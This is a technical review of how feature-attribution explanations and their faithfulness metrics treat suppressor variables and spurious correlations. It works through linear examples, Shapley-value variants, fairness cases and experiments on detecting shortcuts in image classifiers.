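Deleting x₂ causes a drop of about ten points and deleting x₃ causes a drop of less than a tenth of a point, although x₃ is associated with the target and x₂ is not. An explanation that ranks the features x₁, x₂, x₃ will therefore score better on average than one that ranks them x₁, x₃, x₂.

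The result also holds when x₃ is a stronger predictor. After retraining, removing x₃ reduces performance as much as removing x₂ only once x₃ alone is right 93% of the time, which makes it a better predictor than x₁. In this example, the suppressor outranks any independent feature less accurate than that. Whether this ranking is a fault depends on whether an explanation should describe the model or the data.

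### Why retraining and realistic replacements do not help

Haufe and colleagues (2024) extend the criticism to many other feature-removal tests, including ROAR and ROAD. They argue that the problem arises because the metrics don't fully account for how the data arose and how the features depend on each other. The published calculations cover only zeroed weights and shuffled values, but a short additional argument shows that retraining or a realistic baseline would not solve the problem.

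A model retrained without x₂ still cannot cancel the noise. In the two-feature example, no classifier that uses only x₁ can exceed 86.8% accuracy, so ROAR would show a drop of about ten points. Zeroing x₂ in the original model without retraining gives the same 86.8% accuracy, because αx₁ has the same sign as x₁.

A conditional baseline would keep the altered input in distribution. But the new value of x₂ would depend only on x₁ and chance, so it would add no information about y beyond what x₁ already provides, and accuracy still could not exceed 86.8%. Only a replacement that restores the lost information about the noise would prevent the fall in accuracy.

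Information theory gives a name to what these tests measure. The information that two features together carry about y splits into two parts:

I(y; x₁, x₂) = I(y; x₁) + I(y; x₂ | x₁)

In the two-sensor example with a standard normal disturbance, both sensors together provide 1 bit, which is enough to determine y. The first sensor alone provides about 0.49 bits, so x₂ adds about 0.51 bits when x₁ is already known, even though x₂ provides 0 bits by itself. A test that deletes x₂ and keeps x₁ is sensitive to this added information, whereas the statistical association property concerns only what x₂ provides by itself.

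Ignoring conditional usefulness altogether would be a poor remedy, because grading features one at a time can miss an interaction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent coin flips, each 1 or −1, and y is their product. Neither flip alone helps predict y, but together they determine it, and most people would want an explanation to mention both. Martin and Haufe make the same point with the product of two variables that are each 0 or 1. Their example doesn't quite work, because each variable alone is associated with the target. The product is 1 half the time when x₁ is 1 and never when x₁ is 0.

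The two coin flips and the heartbeat all fail the statistical association property, but for different reasons. The flips together determine the target, while the heartbeat only contaminates a measurement of it. A deletion test assigns importance to the features in both cases and cannot distinguish the two.

### Which attribution methods highlight suppressors

The metrics share this behaviour with most of the methods they grade. Wilming and colleagues derived what popular methods assign to each feature in the example with partly shared noise. The table gives the results for x₂, with the formula for integrated gradients worked out directly from that method's definition. (The paper prints squared values there, but its conclusion that the suppressor gets importance is the same.)

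| Method | What it assigns to the suppressor |
|---|---|
| Gradient | w₂ |
| LIME | A number roughly proportional to w₂ |
| Integrated gradients | w₂ times the difference between x₂ and its baseline |
| SHAP, treating features as independent | w₂x₂ |
| SHAP, allowing for dependence | A mixture of x₁ and x₂ |
| Permutation importance | 2α²c²s₁² |
| Partial dependence plot | A line with slope w₂ |
| Counterfactual explanation | A change in x₂ of cs₁/s₂ for each unit of change in x₁, ignoring signs |
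| Activation pattern | 0 |
| FIRM | 0 |
| M-plot | A flat line |

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would alter the decision. With s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, both this change and the gradient are slightly larger in magnitude for the suppressor x₂ than for the informative feature x₁. Both would therefore suggest that x₂ matters at least as much as x₁, although deleting x₁ does about four times as much damage on average.

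Several methods for neural networks, including Guided Backpropagation and the related DeConvNet, reduce to the gradient when the model is linear. Layer-wise relevance propagation and its generalisation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, also highlight suppressors in their standard forms. Wilming, Budding and colleagues add Anchors to this group after testing it on simulated images. Anchors looks for a small set of features that keeps the prediction stable.

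The methods at the bottom of the table avoid the suppressor by using the training data as well as the model. The activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2013, is the covariance between each feature and the model's output. For x₂ it comes to:

w₁cs₁s₂ + w₂s₂² = αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0

Across the data, the output does not vary with x₂, because x₁ tends to be higher when x₂ is high, and this cancels the effect of x₂'s negative weight. FIRM (the feature importance ranking measure) and M-plots average the output over inputs that share a value of the feature, so they also show no effect. A deletion test changes x₂ without changing x₁, so the effects no longer cancel and the output changes.

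PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the idea of activation patterns to neural networks, and in the linear case they assign no attribution to the suppressor. According to Haufe and colleagues, however, methods of this kind either don't apply to non-linear models or do less well in benchmarks with non-linear data.

Shapley values can give the suppressor zero or nonzero attribution, depending on the quantity they divide among the features. One older version divides R², the share of the target's variance that a model accounts for. It gives the suppressor zero when calculated from a single trained model, but not when calculated as its inventors intended, with a separate model for each subset of features. Martin and Haufe stress that the zero holds only for this example and the single-model approximation.

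The cc-Shapley method uses a causal diagram to decide which contributions to count. To judge a feature, it sets the other features to chosen values by intervention instead of observing them, which cuts their links to their usual causes. If an experimenter fixed a patient's glucose at 133, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast could not help to interpret it. Breakfast then gets an importance of zero, while glucose keeps the credit for what the model gains by adjusting for breakfast. When the target is the product of two coin flips, both flips still get credit because they cause it.

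This separates the two kinds of conditional usefulness that a deletion test mixes, but it requires a correct causal diagram, new models for every combination of features, and features that keep the same meaning throughout the dataset. Martin and Haufe note that images usually don't meet the last condition, because a given pixel may show fur in one photograph and snow in the next.

### How large the effect is, and how common

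A large weight does not always mean a large effect on the score. In one example by Haufe and colleagues, the uninformative sensor, a suppressor, has twice the weight of the informative one. The distributions they specify imply that deleting the suppressor would lower accuracy from 99% to 93%, while deleting the informative sensor would lower it to 50%. A deletion test would therefore, on average, give a lower score to a map that followed the weights and ranked the suppressor first than to one that ranked the informative sensor first. The metrics reward a map for including suppressors, but not for ranking them above everything else.

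By accuracy, x₁ always ranks above x₂, because without x₁ the model can only guess. Squared error can reverse this ranking. With s₁² = s₂² = 4 and c = 0.5, the formulas of Wilming and colleagues imply that deleting x₁ lowers the error by 0.61, while deleting the suppressor, x₂, raises it by 0.80. This happens because the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, which makes the outputs too large for such noisy data. If the weights are rescaled to minimise the squared error, x₁ always ranks first, and deleting x₂ still raises the error.

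The proof also covers only a linear model of two features with normal noise. Wilming and colleagues leave non-linear models to future work and do not expect suppressors in real data to be perfectly independent of the target. If a suppressor contains a trace of the signal, highlighting it no longer violates the statistical association property, and it is unclear how much importance the suppressor should get.

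The effect also depends on how much the correction improves the model's accuracy. Suppose the signal in x₁ were three times as strong, so that x₁ = 3y + η₁, with the same noise as in the first table. A classifier using x₁ alone would be right 99.96% of the time, so deleting x₂ would barely reduce accuracy. The share of inputs on which a deletion test gives a better score for ranking the suppressor first would fall from 26% to 2.5%. But the ratio between the two optimal weights would not change, so a gradient map would highlight x₂ as much relative to x₁ as before.

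Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, also found that the strength of the signal matters. They took recordings from 38 electrodes in the brain of one resting epilepsy patient and divided the recordings at random into two made-up conditions. They then added an artificial signal to some of the electrodes in one condition and trained two kinds of linear classifier. Electrodes without the signal got large weights only when the signal was weak compared with the noise, and even then they were unlikely to be among the ten with the highest weights. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda argue that the examples by Haufe and colleagues are specific cases with weak signals.

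The study is more realistic than a two-feature formula because its recordings contain real noise shared between electrodes. But it covers only one patient, examines the weights of linear classifiers instead of deletion scores, and doesn't include a deliberately strong disturbance like the heartbeat in the two-sensor example. It suggests that serious false positives need particular conditions, but doesn't show how often those conditions occur. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say it is not straightforward to tell which case a given problem falls into.

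Haufe and colleagues state that suppressors "occur widely in real-world datasets" but do not give a count. For images, they suggest that lighting, weather, or an object in front of the one being classified could act as suppressors. The effect may be weaker in photographs because the same information appears in many pixels. Lighting changes nearly every pixel, so a model that corrects for it could still estimate it after an evaluator deleted one patch, and filling the patch with realistic content might restore the missing lighting information. When a suppressor is confined to a single feature, such as the patient's age in a medical record, the model cannot estimate it from the other features.

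The same mechanism can distort the importance of features that are associated with the target. In a simulation by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, but Shapley values give it a negative importance because the other features include two measures of blood sugar that both depend on it. They found a milder distortion in real measurements of eight proteins. On their own, high levels of the protein PKC went with slightly higher levels of the target protein, but PKC's Shapley values were mixed or negative. cc-Shapley, which used a known causal diagram of the proteins, kept the slight positive association.

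## Whether an explanation should describe the model or the data

Deletion tests can reward an explanation for highlighting a suppressor, such as age in the blood pressure example. Haufe and colleagues consider this a fault because it violates the statistical association property (SAP), which Wilming and colleagues write as a one-way rule:

xⱼ is important ⇒ xⱼ and the target y are statistically dependent

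Under this rule, a feature independent of the target must get no importance. The rule doesn't specify how much importance the other features should get, so a map that gave zero to every feature would satisfy it. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) has a stricter rule for explanations of data: a feature gets importance if and only if it is associated with the target.

### The case for the property

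People who use explanations often read "important" as "related to the target". Haufe and colleagues give the example of a radiologist checking a model's cancer diagnosis. The radiologist would probably trust the diagnosis if the explanation highlighted tissue that the radiologist also considered cancerous, but might reject the model if the explanation highlighted tissue unrelated to cancer. Rejecting the model would be a mistake if it used that tissue only to cancel noise.

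Scientists looking for new findings face a similar risk. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one part of the brain and uses a reading from an unaffected part to remove noise. An attribution map that highlights both parts could lead researchers to study the wrong one.

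The property also matters for debugging data. If a map highlights a watermark, a developer might conclude that the network has learned a shortcut that will fail on new photographs. Clark and colleagues, who ran the watermark experiment with cats and dogs, point out that the watermark could instead be a suppressor. A model that only cancels the watermark's effect on the picture does not necessarily perform worse when the watermark is absent.

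Haufe and colleagues call the property necessary but not sufficient for choosing interventions. Changing a suppressor in the real world does not change the target, but treating a symptom does not change the disease either, even though the two are associated.

In the 2024 abstract of their paper, Haufe and colleagues wrote that faithfulness metrics "incentivize" attribution to features unrelated to the target. The April 2026 version drops this claim from the abstract but keeps the argument in the body. In the later version, they also accept that there can be several notions of a correct explanation. For example, a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses, including suppressors. Haufe and colleagues therefore now defend the property as a requirement for particular purposes rather than for every explanation.

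### The case for describing the model

On the opposing view, a suppressor is important because the model uses it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that an algorithm's inputs cause its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. They distinguish an object's real features from the values entered into the program. An explanation of the program should therefore report the effect of editing a patient's age in the record, not the effect of the patient growing older.

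Poolpol and colleagues, who compared baselines on breast scans, define faithfulness relative to the learned model, not the underlying task. By this definition, a deletion test that rewards a map for highlighting a suppressor is working correctly.

The two-sensor model from the previous section gives this view strong support. With x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d, consider two inputs:

| Input | Target y | Disturbance d | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ |
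|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The inputs differ only in x₂, so x₂ must be the reason the model gave them different outputs. An explanation that gives x₂ no importance cannot account for the difference. It also violates Sundararajan and colleagues' sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to get non-zero importance if an input and its baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. If B is the baseline for A, no attribution method can satisfy both this axiom and the SAP.

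Haufe and colleagues object that changing a suppressor alone creates inputs the real process would not produce, because the disturbance affects both sensors. They doubt that the model's response to such inputs helps anyone understand the model. This is a reasonable criticism of many deletion tests, but it does not apply here, since A and B can both occur naturally.

### Two kinds of Shapley value

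In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether an explanation should describe the model or the data depends on the application. They compare two ways of computing Shapley values. The interventional version fills in missing features from their marginal distribution, ignoring the known features, while the observational version uses their distribution conditional on the known features.

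The observational version can credit a feature that the model ignores. In an example by Janzing and colleagues, two inputs are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and the model outputs the first. When both are 1, the output is ½ above its average. The observational version credits each input with ¼, because knowing the second reveals the first. The interventional version credits the whole ½ to the first. Janzing and colleagues consider only the interventional answer correct.

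Chen and colleagues prefer the interventional method for loan decisions, because applicants want to know how the bank's model treats them. They trained a logistic regression on a large set of loans to predict defaults. For each applicant, they then set up to ten of the highest-ranked features to their averages, one at a time and in order of rank, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking.

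That result was almost guaranteed. For a linear score with weights βᵢ and feature averages μᵢ, the interventional value is:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Setting a feature to its average lowers the score by exactly this amount, so the experiment is a deletion test whose baseline matches one of the two methods. It also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others, which may not be possible.

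For scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues prefer observational values. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes plus noise, and trained a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The observational values found more of the 40 genes because they spread credit across each group. But interventional values worked about as well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. The elastic net took seconds to fit, compared with six hours to prepare the observational values.

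The observational version can also reveal when a model relies indirectly on an excluded feature. For a model of five-year mortality trained without body mass index, this version still gave the index some credit because it correlates with features such as waist size. Chen and colleagues suggest using this to detect models that depend on a sensitive attribute through correlated features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between the two versions as controversial and compares both on US census data.

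Being "true to the data" in this sense does not satisfy the SAP, however. The gene experiment could not reveal this, because the best possible model there gives weight only to the 40 genes that determine the response, so it has no suppressors. For the two-sensor input from the previous section with x₁ = −2 and x₂ = −3, and a standard normal disturbance, the definitions give:

| Rule | Importance of x₁ | Importance of x₂ |
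|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley value | −2 | 3 |
| Observational Shapley value | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| SAP | Any value | 0 |

The observational version gives the suppressor nearly all the credit because x₁ alone indicates the wrong class. This version accounts for dependence between the features, but it still measures what a feature adds once others are known.

### Using race to remove the effect of race

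A protected attribute, such as race, is a useful test of both positions because auditors need to know whether it affects decisions. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

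Let U be a driver's aggressiveness and A the driver's race, coded as 1 or −1 with equal probability. In a simple version of their linear model, the preference for red cars is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, both measured relative to the average. If U has a variance of 1, the best linear prediction from both features is X − A, which equals U. The best prediction from X alone is X/2. Two equally aggressive drivers then get these predictions:

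| Driver | Preference X | Prediction using X and race | Prediction using X alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, U = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A = −1, U = 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |

Race is a suppressor here. Of the two models, only the one that uses race gives the two drivers the same prediction. Kusner and colleagues call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, allowing for everything that would have changed as a result. The model that uses race meets this condition because a change of race would also change X by the same amount.

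An explanation that describes the model gives race and car preference weights of equal size and opposite sign. This is accurate, but an auditor might take it as evidence of discrimination and tell the insurer to remove race, which would make the predictions unfair. Haufe and colleagues warn about the same mistake in audits of hiring models. They write that an auditor who finds a non-zero weight on a protected attribute still has to determine whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence.

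An explanation that satisfies the SAP avoids this misreading by giving race an importance of zero. But it would mislead an auditor enforcing a rule against using race as an input. It could also hide real discrimination. Suppose the insurer uses the same formula, X − A, in a country where car preference does not depend on race, so X = U. The prediction is now U − A, which differs by 2 between equally aggressive drivers of different races. Race is still independent of accidents, so the SAP still requires its importance to be zero.

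This seems a serious problem for the SAP as an auditing requirement. The SAP compares features with the target, so it cannot expose a bad model that relies on an irrelevant feature. An explanation based on the model alone has the opposite problem, because the weight on race is −1 in both countries and does not show which drivers are treated unfairly. The two cases differ in whether the output varies with race. The covariance between race and the output is 0 in the first country and −1 in the second. Calculating this covariance requires both the model and data from the population where the insurer uses the model.

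### Features that matter only together

The SAP also fails when features are informative only in combination, as in the previous section's product of two coin flips. If the flips are written as fair bits x₁ and x₂, the product becomes their exclusive-or (XOR), so y is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. The SAP requires zero attribution for both bits, even though together they determine y.

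One might hope to fix this with a better statistical rule, which would give credit to both bits here but none to a suppressor. The following two stories show why that cannot work in general:

- **Lamp.** Two switches, x₁ and x₂, control one lamp, and y is 1 when exactly one switch is up.
- **Message.** A sender encrypts a one-bit message y with a random key x₂, and x₁ is the encrypted bit, which is y XOR x₂.

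If all the independent bits are fair, both stories produce the same four combinations with the same probabilities, and the best model in both is x₁ XOR x₂. But the second switch helps cause the lamp's state, while the key is a suppressor, unrelated to the message. Any method that uses only the data and the model must treat the switch and the key alike.

This is why the cc-Shapley method of Martin and Haufe needs a causal diagram. It measures a feature xⱼ against a set S of other features by calculating:

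E[y | xⱼ, do(S)] − E[y | do(S)]

Here E is an average and do(S) means that an experimenter sets the features in S. The method averages this difference over all possible sets, with the same weights as an ordinary Shapley value. For the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y is 1 and its average is ½, these definitions give:

| Rule | Lamp: x₁, x₂ | Message: encrypted bit, key |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
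| Ordinary Shapley value | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| cc-Shapley | ¼, ¼ | ¼, 0 |

If an experimenter overwrites the encrypted bit, the key no longer helps recover the message, so it gets no credit. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets no credit whenever the causal diagram has no open path between it and the target. The switches do have such a path, so they keep their credit even though neither is associated with the lamp on its own. cc-Shapley therefore violates the SAP in this case, which is the correct result.

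The values for the message add up to ¼, although the prediction is ½ above the average. cc-Shapley therefore lacks a useful property of ordinary Shapley values, which always add up to the whole difference. It is also debatable whether the key should get zero attribution, since the encrypted bit is equally useless without it.

Martin and Haufe tested the method on 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each. They compared the importance of one feature alone with its importance in the context of a second feature. When nearly all the paths through the second feature were closed because the arrows on both sides pointed into it, as breakfast and diabetes both point into glucose, observing that feature usually changed the result substantially, while setting it by intervention did not. An algorithm inferred the causal diagrams from the data. It requires linear relationships and noise that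 is not normally distributed, which the simulated systems had but real data may not.

The cc-Shapley formula also uses the target y rather than a particular model's output. A scientist can therefore use it to learn which features carry information about diabetes, but it won't help an auditor find out what an insurer's existing model does with race.

### Methods designed to ignore suppressors

Activation patterns, or Pattern for short, need only the covariance of each feature with the model's output, and no causal diagram. In the example with partly shared noise, with the same numbers as in the previous section, Pattern gives 0.91 to the informative feature and 0 to the suppressor. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for the informative feature leaves out the variance of the target, which doesn't affect the zero.)

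Pattern gives x₂ a value of zero only if the two-sensor model corrects for the disturbance by exactly the right amount. If the model were x₁ − 2x₂, it would subtract the disturbance twice and output y − d. With a disturbance of variance 1, Pattern would then give x₂ a value of −1. This violates the SAP, but it correctly shows that the output varies with the disturbance. Pattern would also detect the unfair insurer, for the same reason. Its main weakness is that it measures only linear association, one feature at a time, so it gives zero to both inputs of an XOR.

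Gjølbye and colleagues address this with PatternLocal, which works on one prediction at a time:

1. Fit a linear approximation to the model around the input, for example with LIME.
2. Take real training examples and give more weight to those close to the input.
3. Calculate each feature's weighted covariance with the output of the linear approximation, and divide by the variance of that output plus a small constant.

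They use the approximation's output in step 3 instead of the true label, because an explanation based on the label would describe the task rather than the model.

One example has two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The features are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d, and the label is the sign of s₁s₂, a continuous version of XOR. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At a point where s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient of this product is −1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 3 for x₃, so the suppressor, x₃, looks most important. PatternLocal gives the three features values in the proportions −1, 2 and 0.

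This zero holds only if weighting the nearby examples leaves the covariances unchanged, which requires a very wide neighbourhood. If all three sources are standard normal and the weights follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, a direct calculation gives the proportions −0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, so the suppressor gets twice as much importance as x₁. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, the result approaches the plain gradient. PatternLocal therefore has to trade off describing the model near one input against removing suppressors.

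Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of 40,000 images (64 × 64 pixels) in which block shapes on a noisy background determine the label. In some versions they smoothed the noise, which lets a model use background pixels to cancel the noise on the shapes. They compared 11 methods, including simple edge detectors that ignore the model. PatternLocal clearly outperformed the rest when the label depended on an XOR of two shapes. It also did best when shapes moved and rotated over unsmoothed noise. When the shapes moved over smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but was no better than the edge detectors, and sometimes worse.

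The edge detectors benefit from the sharp outlines of the shapes. They failed on example brain scans from a second dataset of 7,500 images with artificial lesions, where PatternLocal matched the lesions better than LIME did. For every method, however, Gjølbye and colleagues chose the settings that brought the maps closest to the known answers on separate validation images. Someone explaining a real model doesn't have known answers to use for tuning. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each input, and features that line up across examples, as they often do in medical scans but often don't in ordinary photographs.

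Whitening transforms the data before training so that the features no longer correlate. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested five such transformations with 16 attribution methods and three types of model, using 8 × 8 versions of the XAI-TRIS images. Three closely related ones (sphering, symmetric orthogonalization and optimal signal preservation) brought average accuracy on smoothed backgrounds almost up to the level for unsmoothed ones, but the improvement was not consistent across attribution methods. The two that helped least were Cholesky whitening, which depends on the order of the pixels, and partial regression, which replaces each feature with the part that the others cannot predict.

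Their theoretical analysis suggests the opposite. In the example with two features and partly shared noise, only partial regression made the best model give the suppressor a weight of zero. Clark and colleagues state that this will not hold with more features. However, it does hold for a linear model with exactly known covariances, because the best weight on each transformed feature is proportional to the difference in the original feature's mean between the two classes, which is zero for a suppressor. The poor experimental results may have more to do with three of the four tasks being non-linear, since the transformations remove only linear dependence. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening offers no fundamental protection against highlighting suppressors.

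Even when whitening succeeds, the system uses the suppressor. For the two-sensor data, partial regression replaces x₁ with x₁ − x₂ before the data reach the model. The map then marks only the first transformed feature, but changing the second sensor's reading would still change the prediction. A deletion test would detect this dependence if run on the original readings, but not if run on the transformed features.

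## Scores for models that rely on a spurious correlation

A classifier that relies on a watermark is an easier case than one that relies on a suppressor. The watermark is associated with the target in the training data and the model uses it, so an explanation should highlight it whether the aim is to describe the model or the data. The best-known example comes from PASCAL VOC, a public collection of labelled photographs. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) recounts that Lapuschkin and colleagues found a watermark in the lower left corner of about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures. A classifier recognised horses by the watermark and failed without it.

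A simplified horse classifier shows how the scores work for such a model. Suppose its "horse" score is f = 3w + a, where w is 1 if the watermark is present and a is 1 if a horse is visible, and deleting either feature sets its variable to 0 without side effects.

| Ranked first | Deletion scores | Normalised deletion area ↓ | Map peaks on the horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 4, 1, 0 | 0.38 | No |
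| Horse | 4, 3, 0 | 0.63 | Yes |

The deletion test gives the better score to the map that highlights the watermark. This is correct under Poolpol and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation to identify every region that substantially influences the output and no others.

The last column is a localisation score, which compares the map with a region that people marked. The pointing game checks whether the map's highest value falls inside that region, and relevance mass accuracy measures the share of total attribution inside it. Both would give low scores to faithful maps of the watermark, or of the snow if the marked region were a box around the husky. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that an unfaithful map can also be well localised when the model relies on the object's surroundings.

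### When the two kinds of score disagree

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) used 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. Earlier work showed that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from information outside the tumour, such as which slice of the head the scan shows. They trained one set of networks as usual and another with an extra objective that rewards Grad-CAM maps for moving with the image when it is flipped or cropped.

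| | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game ↑ | 27% | 36% |
| Relevance mass accuracy ↑ | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion area ↑ | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area ↓ | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF ↑ | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The maps moved towards the tumours, but only the insertion score improved. The deletion score worsened, and the score on IROF, a deletion test that removes whole segments of the image, stayed the same. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness. The comparison is weak evidence about the objective, because it used one random seed and the extra training changed the model as well as the maps.

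The good deletion score for pituitary tumours could easily be misread as evidence that the maps faithfully show a shortcut. The ordinary networks classified 95% of these scans correctly, but their maps peaked on the tumour in only 7%. The deletion area was 0.07, the best of the three tumour types, but the insertion area was 0.43, the worst. A simpler explanation is that the "pituitary" probability drops whenever much of the scan is missing, which would make both areas small whatever the map highlights.

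*Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) searches for shortcuts by selecting images on which the model is confident, the insertion score is high and the localisation score is low. It requires a high insertion score because poor localisation alone could be the fault of either the model or the attribution method. In some of the selected images, a network appeared to recognise a "person" by a horse or a motorbike. These were only candidates, since an insertion score can be high for other reasons. The network also labelled a photograph of a motorbike with nobody in it "person", which is more convincing evidence of a shortcut.

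### One deletion score, three kinds of feature

A deletion test that tracks the class score ignores the target, so it cannot tell an informative feature from a spurious correlate or a suppressor. Suppose the model is f = a + w, the target y is 1 or −1, and one input has a = −0.5 and w = 1.5. With a baseline of zero, deleting w first gives scores of 1, −0.5, 0 and deleting a first gives 1, 1.5, 0. A map that ranks w first therefore does better. That is true in each of the following cases, and in each of them a + w is the best linear classifier for the training data:

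- **Informative feature.** Both a and w equal y plus independent noise, and this holds everywhere.
- **Spurious correlate.** The training data are the same, but elsewhere w follows a random sign that has nothing to do with y.
- **Suppressor.** The features are a = y + d and w = −d, so w only cancels a disturbance.

If the noise and the disturbance each have a variance of 1, the model's accuracy is as follows:

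| What w is | Data like the training set | New data from elsewhere | w shuffled among examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative feature | 92% | 92% | 71% |
| Spurious correlate | 92% | 71% | 71% |
| Suppressor | 100% | 100% | 76% |

Only the new data distinguish the spurious correlate from the informative feature and the suppressor. A classifier that ignored w would be right 84% of the time on these data, so relying on w is worse than ignoring it. An ordinary test set often contains the same spurious correlations as the training set, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes, so it would not reveal the problem. Shuffling w would not either, because it lowers accuracy in all three cases. It also breaks the link between an informative feature and its target, and the link between a suppressor and the noise it cancels.

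The correlation therefore has to break as it would in use. For a watermark, this can mean adding it to the same share of images in each class, so that it still covers part of the picture as a real one would. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) includes a similar check in its evaluation of explanations for sound classifiers. It counts a shortcut as learned only if the model does significantly better on test sets with the misleading sound than on matching sets without it.

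Such tests require someone to know or guess which correlation to break, and judging which correlations will hold in practice takes knowledge about the world. The tests also don't locate the shortcut. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, note that data from other sources can reveal a shortcut without showing which part of the image carries it. To find that part, they compare the model's attribution maps with those of two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the background. This works only if the attribution maps are accurate.

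### Whether people notice a planted shortcut

Researchers can check attribution maps by planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the model learned it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto bamboo forests, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. When given only the backgrounds, the network predicted the paired animal 97% of the time, so it had learned the shortcut.

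One study compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with a mask that covered only the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. With a second mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, VarGrad had the highest score, 0.98. The second comparison mostly tests whether a method marks a background the same way with and without an animal, so the two comparisons measure different things, although both masks are supposed to represent the correct map.

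Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), whether a company should sell a dog-breed classifier. With gradient and SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it. They judged models with other faults mainly by their wrong predictions.

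*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) repeated the idea with aeroplanes on coasts and cats in bedrooms. When the researchers swapped the backgrounds, the network's answer matched the background in 65% of pictures and the object in the other 35%. They scored the maps by their similarity to the background, which they treated as the correct answer. A variant of integrated gradients that marked the sky scored 0.81, while plain integrated gradients, which marked both the sky and the aeroplane, scored 0.25. But a model with a planted shortcut may still use other features, and here the object decided the answer in about a third of the conflicts, so a map that marks both may be more accurate than its score suggests.

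### Maps that show a shortcut the model does not use

A map that highlights a planted shortcut is useful evidence only if the same method leaves the region alone when the model doesn't rely on it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They measured reliance directly, by adding the signal to images that the model had not assigned to that class:

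spurious score = P(model predicts the class after the signal is added | it did not before)

Models above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and models below 0.1 for every signal counted as normal. The table shows how similar the maps of tagged images were to a mask containing only the tag.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, normal model |
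|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps resembled the tag almost as much when the model ignored it as when the model relied on it, and the gradient maps resembled it slightly more when the model ignored it. Some of this similarity may come from the measure, since a mask that is black nearly everywhere will resemble any mostly dark map. Still, the gap between the two kinds of model is small enough that a highlighted tag does not prove the model uses a shortcut. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it.

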